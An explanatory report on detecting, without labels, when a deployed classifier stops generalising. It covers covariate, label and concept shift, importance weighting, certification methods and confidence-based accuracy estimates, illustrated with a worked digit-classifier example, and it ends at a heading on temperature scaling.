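# Detecting without labels that a deployed classifier does not generalise

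## The situation, the data at hand and the terms needed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or an image of a handwritten digit to one of the numbers from 0 to 9. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They collect examples, each with its correct class (its label), fit the classifier to most of them, and hold out the rest. They then use the classifier's accuracy on these held-out examples, meaning the share it gets right, to predict how well it will do in use.

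The forecast rests on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but often they don't. A hospital may buy a model that another hospital developed, or farmers may start using a phone app trained on laboratory photographs. The new users have plenty of inputs but no labels, because labelling takes an expert's time. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common case and calls estimating a model's accuracy in it "performance prediction". *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging, where a local hospital may scan with a different protocol and have no expert annotations, so it often cannot tell whether a model still works on its scans.

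Source data come from the distribution on which the developers trained the classifier, and include the labelled held-out examples. Target data are the unlabelled inputs that the deployed classifier now receives, and have the same classes as the source data.

This report uses an invented running example. Someone trains a ten-class digit classifier on 500 labelled images. It classifies all 500 correctly, along with 184 of 200 held-out images from the same source (92%). The classifier's owner then receives 2,000 unlabelled digit images from another source and wants to know whether accuracy on them is still near 92%.

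### Overfitting, and failure on another dataset

Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training sample that do not hold for new data, even new data from the same source. It causes a gap between training accuracy and held-out source accuracy. In the digit case the gap is 8 percentage points, and the owner needed only labelled source data to find it. The measurement is rough because, with 200 held-out images, the 95% confidence interval around the 92% accuracy runs from about 87% to 95%. The measurement is also valid only if the developer did not keep adjusting the classifier until it did well on those 200 images.

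The 92% already includes the effect of overfitting, so a gap of 8 points is no reason to expect less than 92% on further source images. A tiny gap also does not protect against lower accuracy on images from elsewhere, and there is a well-documented case of this.

In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) fine-tuned MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network, on PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs in 38 classes, mostly shot under controlled conditions against clean backgrounds. The network's accuracy on 8,146 held-out PlantVillage images was 99.77%. Since training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the overfitting gap was at most 0.23 percentage points. They then tested the same network on 252 field photographs from the PlantDoc collection, covering 27 classes they had matched by hand to PlantVillage classes. Its accuracy on these was 28.57%.

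The small test set does not explain the collapse, because the 95% interval runs only from 23.3% to 34.4%. The mismatch in the number of classes does not explain it either, because accuracy rose to just 31.35% when Ho-Lam and Nguyen barred the network from choosing any class outside the 27. They trained each model only once, but in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse with a different network and five training runs. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and was averaged over classes, fell from 98.91% on PlantVillage to 11.46% on PlantDoc.

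Ho-Lam and Nguyen also looked for the reason, using Grad-CAM, a technique that produces a heat map of the image regions with the most influence on a prediction. In every PlantDoc example they show, more than 80% of the heat lay outside the leaf, even when the network classified the image correctly. They present this as a qualitative finding because it rests on a handful of pictures and the percentage depends on how one outlines the leaf. Still, it fits the numbers well, and the network had apparently learned, in part, to recognise how PlantVillage photographs look.

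Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a useful piece of bookkeeping for such drops. Write L for an error rate, S for the old test set and D for the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows when developers tune a model against its own test set. The last bracket is sampling error, at most about two points either way for 2,000 images. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which no amount of labelled source data can measure, because none of that data comes from D′. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models kept almost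 the same ranking, and the better ones lost less, which is the opposite of what tuning against the old test sets would produce. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images. Some loss on a second dataset should therefore be expected even when people try hard to avoid it.

### Why a small training set makes both more likely

Many different rules fit a few examples. Suppose a two-class training set has ten images, and an irrelevant feature, such as a dark pixel in one corner, appears in each image with probability one half, regardless of class. The chance that it matches the labels on all ten images is 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 independent features like this, about ten will match perfectly, and a flexible classifier can rely on any of them. With 50 images, the expected number of perfect matches falls below one in a hundred billion. Real classifiers combine features, which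 creates far more candidates, so 50 images are far too few in practice. Features that match by coincidence don't predict the labels of held-out images, so the classifier is less accurate on those images than on the training set, which is an ordinary overfitting gap.

Other accidental patterns appear throughout the source data. If every photograph of a diseased leaf, including the held-out ones, has a grey background and every photograph of a healthy leaf has a black one, a classifier that reads the background will score well on both the training and held-out photographs. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), shortcuts give good performance on the training set and on a test set from the same distribution, but poor performance outside that distribution.

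Classifiers are more likely to learn shortcuts from small datasets because these tend to come from one camera, one clinic or a few people, and so contain few examples that break the accidental pattern. A large network may memorise those exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). More data of the same kind does not guarantee a fix. The PlantVillage network learned a shortcut despite having 38,013 training images.

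Park and Jung (2026), in *CNN-Based Classification of Ziziphus Seeds with Focal Loss*, show that a classifier built from a small dataset can generalise poorly. They had 817 images, including rotated copies, of a seed used as a herbal medicine and its usual counterfeit. Average accuracy over 25 training runs was 98.26% on held-out images but 82.08% on seeds of other origin photographed with another camera. The classifier used size as a shortcut, since counterfeit seeds are larger on average, and its errors fell mainly on large genuine seeds and small counterfeit ones. The background was not the cause, because Park and Jung had removed it beforehand.

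Their other results are more troubling for anyone who relies on a held-out score. One variant of the training procedure, which rescaled the training images at random, averaged 99.08% at the source and 82.13% on the new camera's images. Another, which gave more weight to hard examples, averaged 98.99% and 90.88%. The first variant's scores also varied far more from run to run on the new images, with a standard deviation of 9.72 points against 0.63 at the source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure like this underspecified, because it can return many classifiers with equally strong held-out scores that behave very differently in use.

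A classifier of medical images can rely on signs of the scanner or hospital, much as other classifiers rely on the background. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the hospital system from a chest X-ray alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two largest systems. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia, with all the COVID-19 images from a German collection and all the others from an American one. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random COVID-19 image above a random image of other pneumonia, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from the same two collections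 but 0.38 on images from elsewhere, worse than guessing. When they took both classes from a single regional health system in Spain, the AUC was 0.96 on held-out images from that system and 0.63 on images from elsewhere, which is better but still far from usable.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, formally separate the effect of a small training set from that of distribution shift. When the training set is too small, the distribution the classifier has learned differs from the source distribution. Under distribution shift, the source distribution differs from the target distribution. Collecting more source data can reduce the error from a small sample, but not the difference between the source and target distributions. Detavernier and De Bock point out that nobody can measure this difference without labelled target data.

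### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in source and target. Write X for the input and Y for the label. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and the standard kinds of shift, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets them out, differ in which factor changes.

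In covariate shift the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians, but the classifier can fail because it learned its rule only from the kinds of input the source contained. Its behaviour on other kinds is largely arbitrary. The leaf photographs are probably closest to this kind of shift.

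In label shift the class proportions, P(Y), change while the inputs within each class stay the same. A doctor sees far more influenza in January than in July, but a patient with influenza has the same symptoms in both months. Medical papers call this prevalence shift. The changes can be large. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1.2% and 1.0% at the other two. Real shifts are usually mixtures, and this one was not pure label shift either, because the images also differed enough for a network to recognise the hospital from them.

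Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), which means the same input now has a different correct label. Stricter definitions also require the distribution of inputs to stay fixed. For example, many Europeans write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, which an American reader may mistake for a 7. If the digit classifier learned from American handwriting and the 2,000 new images are European, the same strokes can have a different correct label. Nothing in the image shows this change, so concept shift is the hardest of the three to detect without labels.

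Some shifts are harmless. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, mention mild image corruption that changes the inputs without affecting a classifier's performance. A harmful shift lowers accuracy by more than a stated margin, and the owner of the digit classifier needs to catch these shifts. Doing so requires some assumption about the kind of shift. Tasche (2026) writes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that covariate shift and label shift are arguably the most popular assumptions, and that without any assumption one cannot meaningfully predict the target labels.

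### Confidence, calibration and reliability scores

Most modern classifiers produce a probability for every class. A neural network computes a raw number z for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. If an image gets 0.84 for "7", 0.11 for "1" and 0.05 spread over the other eight digits, the prediction is 7 and the confidence is 0.84.

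A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Among all the images to which it gives a confidence of about 0.9, for instance, about 90% of the predictions are right. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives the example of a batch with an average confidence of 0.9, which should have an accuracy close to 90% if the classifier is well calibrated. However, a badly calibrated classifier can also have an average confidence that matches its accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives half its predictions a confidence of 1.0 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.8 and gets them all right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 90%, although its confidence is wrong for each half.

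Li and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident, and that when some classes are much more common than others, the networks are too confident in predictions of common classes and not confident enough in predictions of rare ones. Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the data distribution. One can check and correct it on labelled source data, but a shift in the distribution can make the classifier miscalibrated again.

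A reliability score is any number, computed without the true label, that is meant to indicate how far one can trust a prediction or a batch of predictions. The simplest is confidence. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, use the similar term "reliability metric" for single predictions only, but batches matter at least as much for detecting a shift. Dadalto and colleagues treat both levels as statistical tests. The test for a single input rejects the prediction if its score falls below a threshold. The test for a batch compares the distribution of its scores with the distribution on a reference batch from the source. Dadalto and colleagues consider the single-input test ill suited to detecting distribution shift.

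Suppose 5% of source images score below some threshold, because every source contains a few smudged or ambiguous digits. One new image below the threshold is then only weak evidence that the inputs have changed. In a batch of 2,000 new images, about 100 would fall below it by chance, give or take 20. If 400 do, the inputs have almost certainly changed.

A batch score has the opposite weakness, since it does not identify any particular image. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 digits came through a faulty scanner and the classifier gets them all wrong. Accuracy over the batch falls by at most 5 points, and the average score may hardly move. Sorting the images by their individual scores might put those 100 at the top of the list.

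## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about accuracy

Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, as in the batch of digits with too many low scores, and how often the classifier now predicts each class. Accuracy is harder to determine because it depends on how inputs and labels are related in the target distribution, and the owner has only the inputs.

### The same inputs with two sets of labels

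Suppose two people label the 2,000 new images. Anna gives each image the class the classifier predicted. Ben gives each image the digit after the predicted one, with 0 following 9. The classifier is right on all 2,000 images by Anna's labels and wrong on all of them by Ben's.

Any reliability score can use the source data, the classifier's inner workings and the 2,000 images, but not the target labels. These inputs are identical in the two cases, so the score is too. An accuracy estimate that is exactly right for Anna's labels is therefore 100 percentage points off for Ben's.

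Nothing in the unlabelled images rules out Ben's way of labelling digits. The owner can reject it only by knowing how people label digits. Every accuracy estimate made without target labels relies on some outside knowledge like this, even if it is unstated.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn this into an exact condition. They assume that the classifier's owner knows exactly the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and the distribution of inputs in the target, which is far more than anyone knows in practice. A quantity is identifiable if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, determines its value. They show that, for an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if this knowledge and these assumptions leave only one possible P(Y | X) in the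 target.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because the label probabilities for each target input give the classifier's probability of being right on it, and its accuracy is the average of these probabilities. For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities, p and p′, both fit everything known about a two-class problem. Where they differ, let a classifier predict class 0 if p makes class 1 more likely than p′ does, and class 1 if p makes it less likely. On each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′, so its overall accuracy is lower under p. The known facts fit both p and p′, so they are not enough to determine the classifier's accuracy.

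Collecting more target inputs doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a larger unlabelled sample gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution but doesn't reveal which of the compatible labellings is correct. If the labelling rule is equally likely, a priori, to have changed or stayed the same, and the inputs have the same distribution either way, then any test based on the inputs alone is wrong half the time, as *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) shows.

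### One change in the inputs, three answers about accuracy

A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Every input is of type a or type b, and the classifier predicts class 1 for b and class 0 for a. In the source the two classes are equally common, and type b makes up 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0. Out of 1,000 source inputs, this gives:

| | Class 1 | Class 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
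| Type b (prediction: 1) | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Type a (prediction: 0) | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The classifier is right on 450 + 350 = 800 of the 1,000 source inputs, so source accuracy is 80%. In the target, the owner can see only that 78% of inputs are of type b, up from 60% in the source.

Under covariate shift, each type keeps its label probabilities. In the source, 450 of 600 type b inputs belong to class 1 (75%), and 350 of 400 type a inputs belong to class 0 (87.5%). With the new mix of types, target accuracy is

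0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 0.585 + 0.1925 = 77.75%.

Under label shift, each class keeps its mix of types, so the extra type b inputs must come from a larger share of class 1. Call that share q. Then

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, which gives q = 0.8.

The classifier is still right on 90% of class 1 and 70% of class 0, so target accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.72 + 0.14 = 86%.

If the labels of a given type of input can change freely, as in concept shift, accuracy can take any value from 0% to 100%. It is 100% if every b in the target belongs to class 1 and every a to class 0, 0% if these labels are reversed, and somewhere in between for a mixture of the two.

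The same 18-point change in the inputs could therefore accompany a small loss of accuracy, a sizeable gain or total failure. An alarm that fires because the inputs have changed does not even show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

Knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift is not enough. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can be right under both, and illustrate this with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. Their claim that the two assumptions then give different errors for every classifier is slightly too strong, because of a sign error in the last step of their calculation. If type b made up 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0, the classifier would be right 90% of the time on each class and on each type, and both assumptions would predict 90% accuracy whatever the new mix. In the original example they disagree because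 the classifier does better on class 1 than on class 0, and better on type a than on type b. Choosing the wrong one of these two assumptions therefore matters less when a classifier is about equally accurate on every class and every kind of input, though concept shift can still make either estimate badly wrong.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the share of type b must lie between 30% (all class 0) and 90% (all class 1), so a target with 95% type b would rule out label shift. A share of 78% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift, because covariate shift can produce any mix of the two types.

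### Importance weighting

Both calculations are cases of importance weighting. The owner takes labelled source examples, counts some more heavily and others less so that together they resemble the target, and computes the error rate on the weighted collection. The correct weight for an example with input x and label y is

w(x, y) = P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y).

The owner cannot compute this ratio directly because it involves the target labels, but each assumption cancels the unknown part. If P(Y | X) is the same in source and target, the ratio reduces to P_target(x) / P_source(x), which depends only on the inputs. If P(X | Y) is the same, it reduces to P_target(y) / P_source(y), the ratio of class shares.

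In the example, the classifier makes 200 errors on 1,000 source inputs: 150 on type b inputs of class 0, and 50 on type a inputs of class 1. Under covariate shift, type b gets the weight 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 and type a gets 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. The weighted number of errors is 150 × 1.3 + 50 × 0.55 = 222.5, an error rate of 22.25%. Under label shift, class 1 gets the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and class 0 gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted number of errors is 150 × 0.4 + 50 × 1.6 = 140, an error rate of 14%. These error rates match the earlier accuracies of 77.75% and 86%.

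**Weighting for covariate shift needs overlap.** Weighting can make a rare source example count for more, but it cannot replace missing examples. Suppose 20% of target inputs are of type a, 70% are of type b, and 10% are of a new type c. If the classifier is 87.5% accurate on type a and 75% accurate on type b, those types contribute 0.20 × 0.875 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.70, or 70 points of accuracy. Type c may contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the owner knows only that accuracy lies between 70% and 80%. Assuming that P(Y | X) stays the same does not narrow this range, because, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out, the source label probabilities are arbitrary for inputs that never occur in the source.

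Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If one style of handwriting accounts for 2 of the owner's 200 held-out images but half of the target data, each of those two images determines 25 percentage points of the accuracy estimate. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem in training prediction models, where a few very large weights can greatly increase the variance of the result. Its method raises the weights to various powers between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting) and averages the resulting models. Milder weights make the result more stable but correct less of the shift.

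Images pose a further difficulty because nobody can count how often each possible image occurs. The usual substitute is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then compute the weights from its probabilities. If this classifier can separate the two collections perfectly, they do not overlap and the method cannot work. This is a realistic worry because the network of Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital system from an X-ray almost without error.

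**Estimating accuracy under label shift requires the target class shares**, which the owner cannot observe either. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate them from the classifier's predictions. In its example, a pneumonia classifier was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, but in January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The true share may be higher or lower than 5% because the classifier makes mistakes. The owner can use labelled source data to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake. Under label shift, those rates are the same in the target data, so the owner can use them to estimate the true shares from the predictions.

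For several classes, this means solving a set of linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, a table with the share of source examples for each combination of predicted and true class, and let μ be the list of target shares for each predicted class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) gives the solution compactly as w = C⁻¹μ. In the example the equations are

0.45w₁ + 0.15w₀ = 0.78 and 0.05w₁ + 0.35w₀ = 0.22,

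and their solution is w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4, the weights used above.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that the matrix C has an inverse. The classifier must be able to tell the classes apart, though it need not be accurate or well calibrated. The worse it separates them, the more the method magnifies sampling error. In the example, q equals the share of type b minus 0.3, divided by 0.6, so a one-point error in the share becomes an error of 1.7 points in q. If type b made up 80% of class 0 instead of 30%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the same error would become 10 points. The owner of the digit classifier also has only about 20 held-out images per class, so each per-class accuracy estimate has a standard error of around 6 points.

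Still, ten class shares are much easier to estimate than a ratio of densities over all possible images. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) relaxes the assumption a little by letting the class shares change differently in each known group, such as men and women. The error within a group is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR, where π is the group's new share of class 1, TPR is the share of class 1 that the classifier gets right and FPR is the share of class 0 that it gets wrong. With π = 0.8, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.3, this is again 14%. The overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size.

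### What a wrong assumption costs

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested what happens when the assumption does not match the actual change. They used public data from a music streaming service and a classifier that predicts churn, or which customers will not renew their subscriptions. One of the classifier's inputs is how much each customer has recently listened.

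The researchers made recorded listening fall in two ways. In one scenario, they included more customers who really did listen less. Such customers are more likely to leave, and the relation between listening and leaving stays about the same, so this is roughly covariate shift. In the other, only the records changed. The researchers simulated a data-processing step that failed to match customers with their listening history by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. These customers were as active as before and no more likely to leave. A further scenario combined both changes.

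Leest and colleagues then estimated the classifier's F1 score without the new labels, using two methods and a baseline that assumed the score had not changed. The first method, importance weighting, used the covariate-shift weights. The second, optimal transport, pairs each new record with a labelled old one so that the paired records are as similar as possible overall, then gives the new record the old one's label. This makes sense if the customers' records have changed but the customers themselves have not. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), which introduced the optimal transport estimator, acknowledges that estimating performance without labels is feasible only under additional constraints. The table shows the mean absolute error of each estimate over 30 draws, on a scale where F1 runs from 0 to 1.

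| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records only | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well under the change it assumes but otherwise did worse than assuming no change, and optimal transport did much worse. When the records failed, importance weighting treated the rows with zero activity like the truly inactive customers in the old data, who leave more often. When behaviour changed, optimal transport gave the new inactive customers the labels of more active ones.

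These results come from one classifier on one dataset, with simulated changes, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to other cases. The pattern of errors should carry over, because it follows from what each method assumes. Recorded activity fell in both scenarios, so it is hard to choose the method by looking at the inputs.

Leest and colleagues propose examining the data pipeline as well. If, for instance, a log shows that a matching step failed for half the rows, one can reproduce the fault on labelled old data, weight those data to account for any change in the customers, and measure performance on the result. Across twelve tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.026 with this method, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. The comparison favours the method because the researchers specified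 which faults had occurred. In a separate twelve-week trial on the churn data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled from the week before.

### Certificates instead of estimates

Importance weighting takes its whole assumption on trust. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask how much of it an algorithm can check. Their algorithms receive labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and they may refuse the job. An algorithm either rejects the target data or accepts them and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

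- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the target is at most ε, a margin chosen in advance.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

Soundness must hold for any distribution of target inputs, even if they don't overlap with the source inputs. This is consistent with the result about Anna and Ben because the theory's assumptions rule out Ben's labels. In its basic form, the theory assumes that a single rule from a specified family labels both source and target without error. The remaining risk is that the target inputs lie where the source data don't determine the rule, and unlabelled inputs can reveal this.

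The simplest case is a rule that separates two classes by a flat boundary through the origin. Enough source data determine the boundary almost exactly, so all plausible boundaries agree on most inputs and differ only in a thin region. The algorithm counts the target inputs in that region and rejects if there are many. If there are few, it can safely accept, because every plausible rule, including the true one, labels nearly all the target inputs the same way. Error bounds based on disagreement between trained models use a related idea.

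For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as x₁ or x₁x₂. The algorithm rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between source and target. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. The true rule is usually not a polynomial, so the proof also needs two polynomials, one that is never above the true rule and one that is never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the source. Such a pair exists for decision trees and several other families of rules when the source inputs follow a normal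 distribution or are independent fair coin flips, depending on the family.

These requirements are strong, and nobody can check the one on the labels. The theory can relax it by using λ, the smallest total of source error and target error that any one rule in the family achieves. If λ is zero, a single rule fits both datasets perfectly. In the general theorem for the moment method, the guaranteed error is 32λ + ε, so even λ = 0.01 allows an error of 32%. Measuring λ would require target labels. Klivans and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on λ, and their proof again uses reversed labels. An algorithm that accepts a target identical to the source must also accept one with the same inputs and every label reversed, because it receives the same data in both cases.

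Even with λ = 0, some families of rules require an impractical number of examples. One is the family of monotone rules, in which switching a feature on never changes the prediction from class 1 to class 0. For inputs with d on-off features, where d is large, an algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from either the source or the target. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 2.8 billion examples.

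*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the theory to neural networks. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that refuse single inputs instead of the whole batch. They prove that, without assumptions about the source inputs, an efficient algorithm for refusing single inputs yields an efficient one for refusing whole batches, and vice versa. Efficient certification therefore needs some assumption about the source inputs, even for flat boundaries, unless a long-standing problem that most theorists consider intractable turns out to be easy. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) give much faster algorithms for refusing single inputs. Their error bound still contains the target part of λ,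 and it divides the source part by the share of source inputs that the algorithm may refuse, so a limit of 5% multiplies the source part by 20.

The owner of the digit classifier cannot run one of these algorithms on the 2,000 images, because each algorithm certifies a classifier that it has trained itself, and scanned digits do not follow a normal distribution. A rejection would also be weak evidence that the classifier fails, since the definition allows an algorithm to reject every shift, even a harmless one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues address this with a variant that must accept small shifts in the inputs. The theory remains useful because it splits the assumption into two parts. Unlabelled data can be used to check whether the target inputs stay in the region where the source data determine the labelling rule, but only knowledge of the subject can support the claim that the rule has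 not changed.

### Choosing an assumption

The most useful such knowledge is often the direction of cause and effect. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, and Lipton and colleagues show how this fails in such a case. A patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in normal times. Covariate shift fits better where the input causes the label, for example when a customer's listening habits influence the decision to leave.

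Label shift is a plausible assumption for handwritten digits only if the new images come from similar writers and scanners. A writer decides on a 7 and then draws it, so the label comes before the image, but if the new writers form their sevens differently, the inputs within that class have changed and the assumption fails. The owner knows only that the images come from another source, which is a poor basis for assuming either label shift or covariate shift.

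Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a compromise called sparse joint shift. The class shares and a few features may change together, while the other features keep the same distribution given the class and those few features. In their example, churn rises in some states and falls in others, but customers in the same state with the same outcome look as they did before. Unlabelled data are then enough to identify the shift, provided that the unchanged features differ enough between classes. The assumption suits tables with named columns, but it is hard to see how to apply it to pixels, since a new scanner changes nearly all of them at once.

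| Assumption | What becomes estimable without target labels | Knowledge that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The mix of inputs and predictions; accuracy may be anything from 0 to 100% | None needed |
| Covariate shift, with overlap | Accuracy, by weighting source examples by input | The same labelling rules and equipment, with a different mix of cases |
| Label shift | Class shares and accuracy, from the confusion matrix | The class causes the input, and only its frequency has changed, as with influenza in winter |
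| Sparse joint shift | Class shares, the shifted features and accuracy | Only a few known features, such as location, have changed along with the classes |
| Changed records, unchanged cases | Accuracy, by reproducing the fault on labelled data or by optimal transport | Logs that show a failed or altered processing step |
| One rule from a known family fits source and target (small λ), and the source inputs have a known distribution | An upper limit on the error of a newly trained classifier, if the test accepts | A stable definition of the classes, and a known process that generates the source inputs |

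## Estimating accuracy from the classifier's own confidence

The owner of the digit classifier has little reason to assume either covariate shift or label shift, but can still use the classifier's confidence, which is clearly lower on average for the 2,000 new images than for source images. Several methods estimate accuracy from such a drop, using only the classifier's outputs and the labelled held-out images. Each method assumes that some relation between confidence and correctness in the source data also holds in the target data, which cannot be verified without target labels. The methods assume different relations, and their estimates in the digit case differ by up to 23 percentage points.

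### Three estimates for the digit classifier

Average confidence, the simplest method, takes the mean confidence on the target data as the accuracy estimate:

estimate = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ),

where c(xᵢ) is the confidence for image i and n is the number of target images. The estimate is right if the classifier is well calibrated on the target data.

Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence:

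estimate = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence).

The classifier may now be overconfident, as long as it is overconfident by the same number of points on both datasets.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts images instead of averaging the classifier's confidence. It sets a threshold t so that the share of held-out source images with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate on those images. The estimated accuracy on the target images is the share of them with confidence of at least t.

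The digit classifier's outputs look like this:

| | Held-out source images | Target images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 200 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 92% | unknown |
| Mean confidence | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Images below the ATC threshold | 16 (8%) | 760 (38%) |

The threshold leaves 16 source images below it because the classifier makes 16 errors on the source images. The three estimates are:

- Average confidence: 85%
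- DoC: 92 − (96 − 85) = 81%
- ATC: 1 − 760/2,000 = 62%

The average-confidence estimate is 4 points higher than the DoC estimate because the classifier is overconfident by 4 points on source data, and DoC subtracts this excess.

The DoC and ATC estimates differ by 19 points because DoC averages confidence, whereas ATC counts the images below a threshold. Suppose that images above the threshold typically have a confidence of about 0.98 and images below it about 0.65. An image that moves from the upper group to the lower one then reduces the total confidence by about 0.33, so it counts as a third of an error in DoC but a whole error in ATC. The share of images below the threshold is 30 points higher on the target than on the source, which lowers the ATC estimate by 30 points but mean confidence by only about 10.

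ATC in effect declares every prediction above the threshold correct and every prediction below it wrong. Many of these verdicts are false, but the estimate is still exact if the false verdicts cancel out:

ATC estimate − true accuracy = (wrong predictions above t − correct predictions below t) / n.

ATC sets its threshold so that the held-out source images have as many correct predictions below it as errors above it. Suppose 10 of the 16 source predictions below the threshold are wrong and 6 are correct, so that the classifier's other 6 errors are above it. If both groups kept these error rates on the target, the classifier would make about 475 errors on the 760 target images below the threshold and 40 on the 1,240 above it. Its accuracy would be 74%, and the ATC estimate would be 12 points too low. ATC can be right about the target only if predictions have become less reliable at the same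 level of confidence. This often happens under distribution shift, which probably helps explain why ATC has done well in many tests.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

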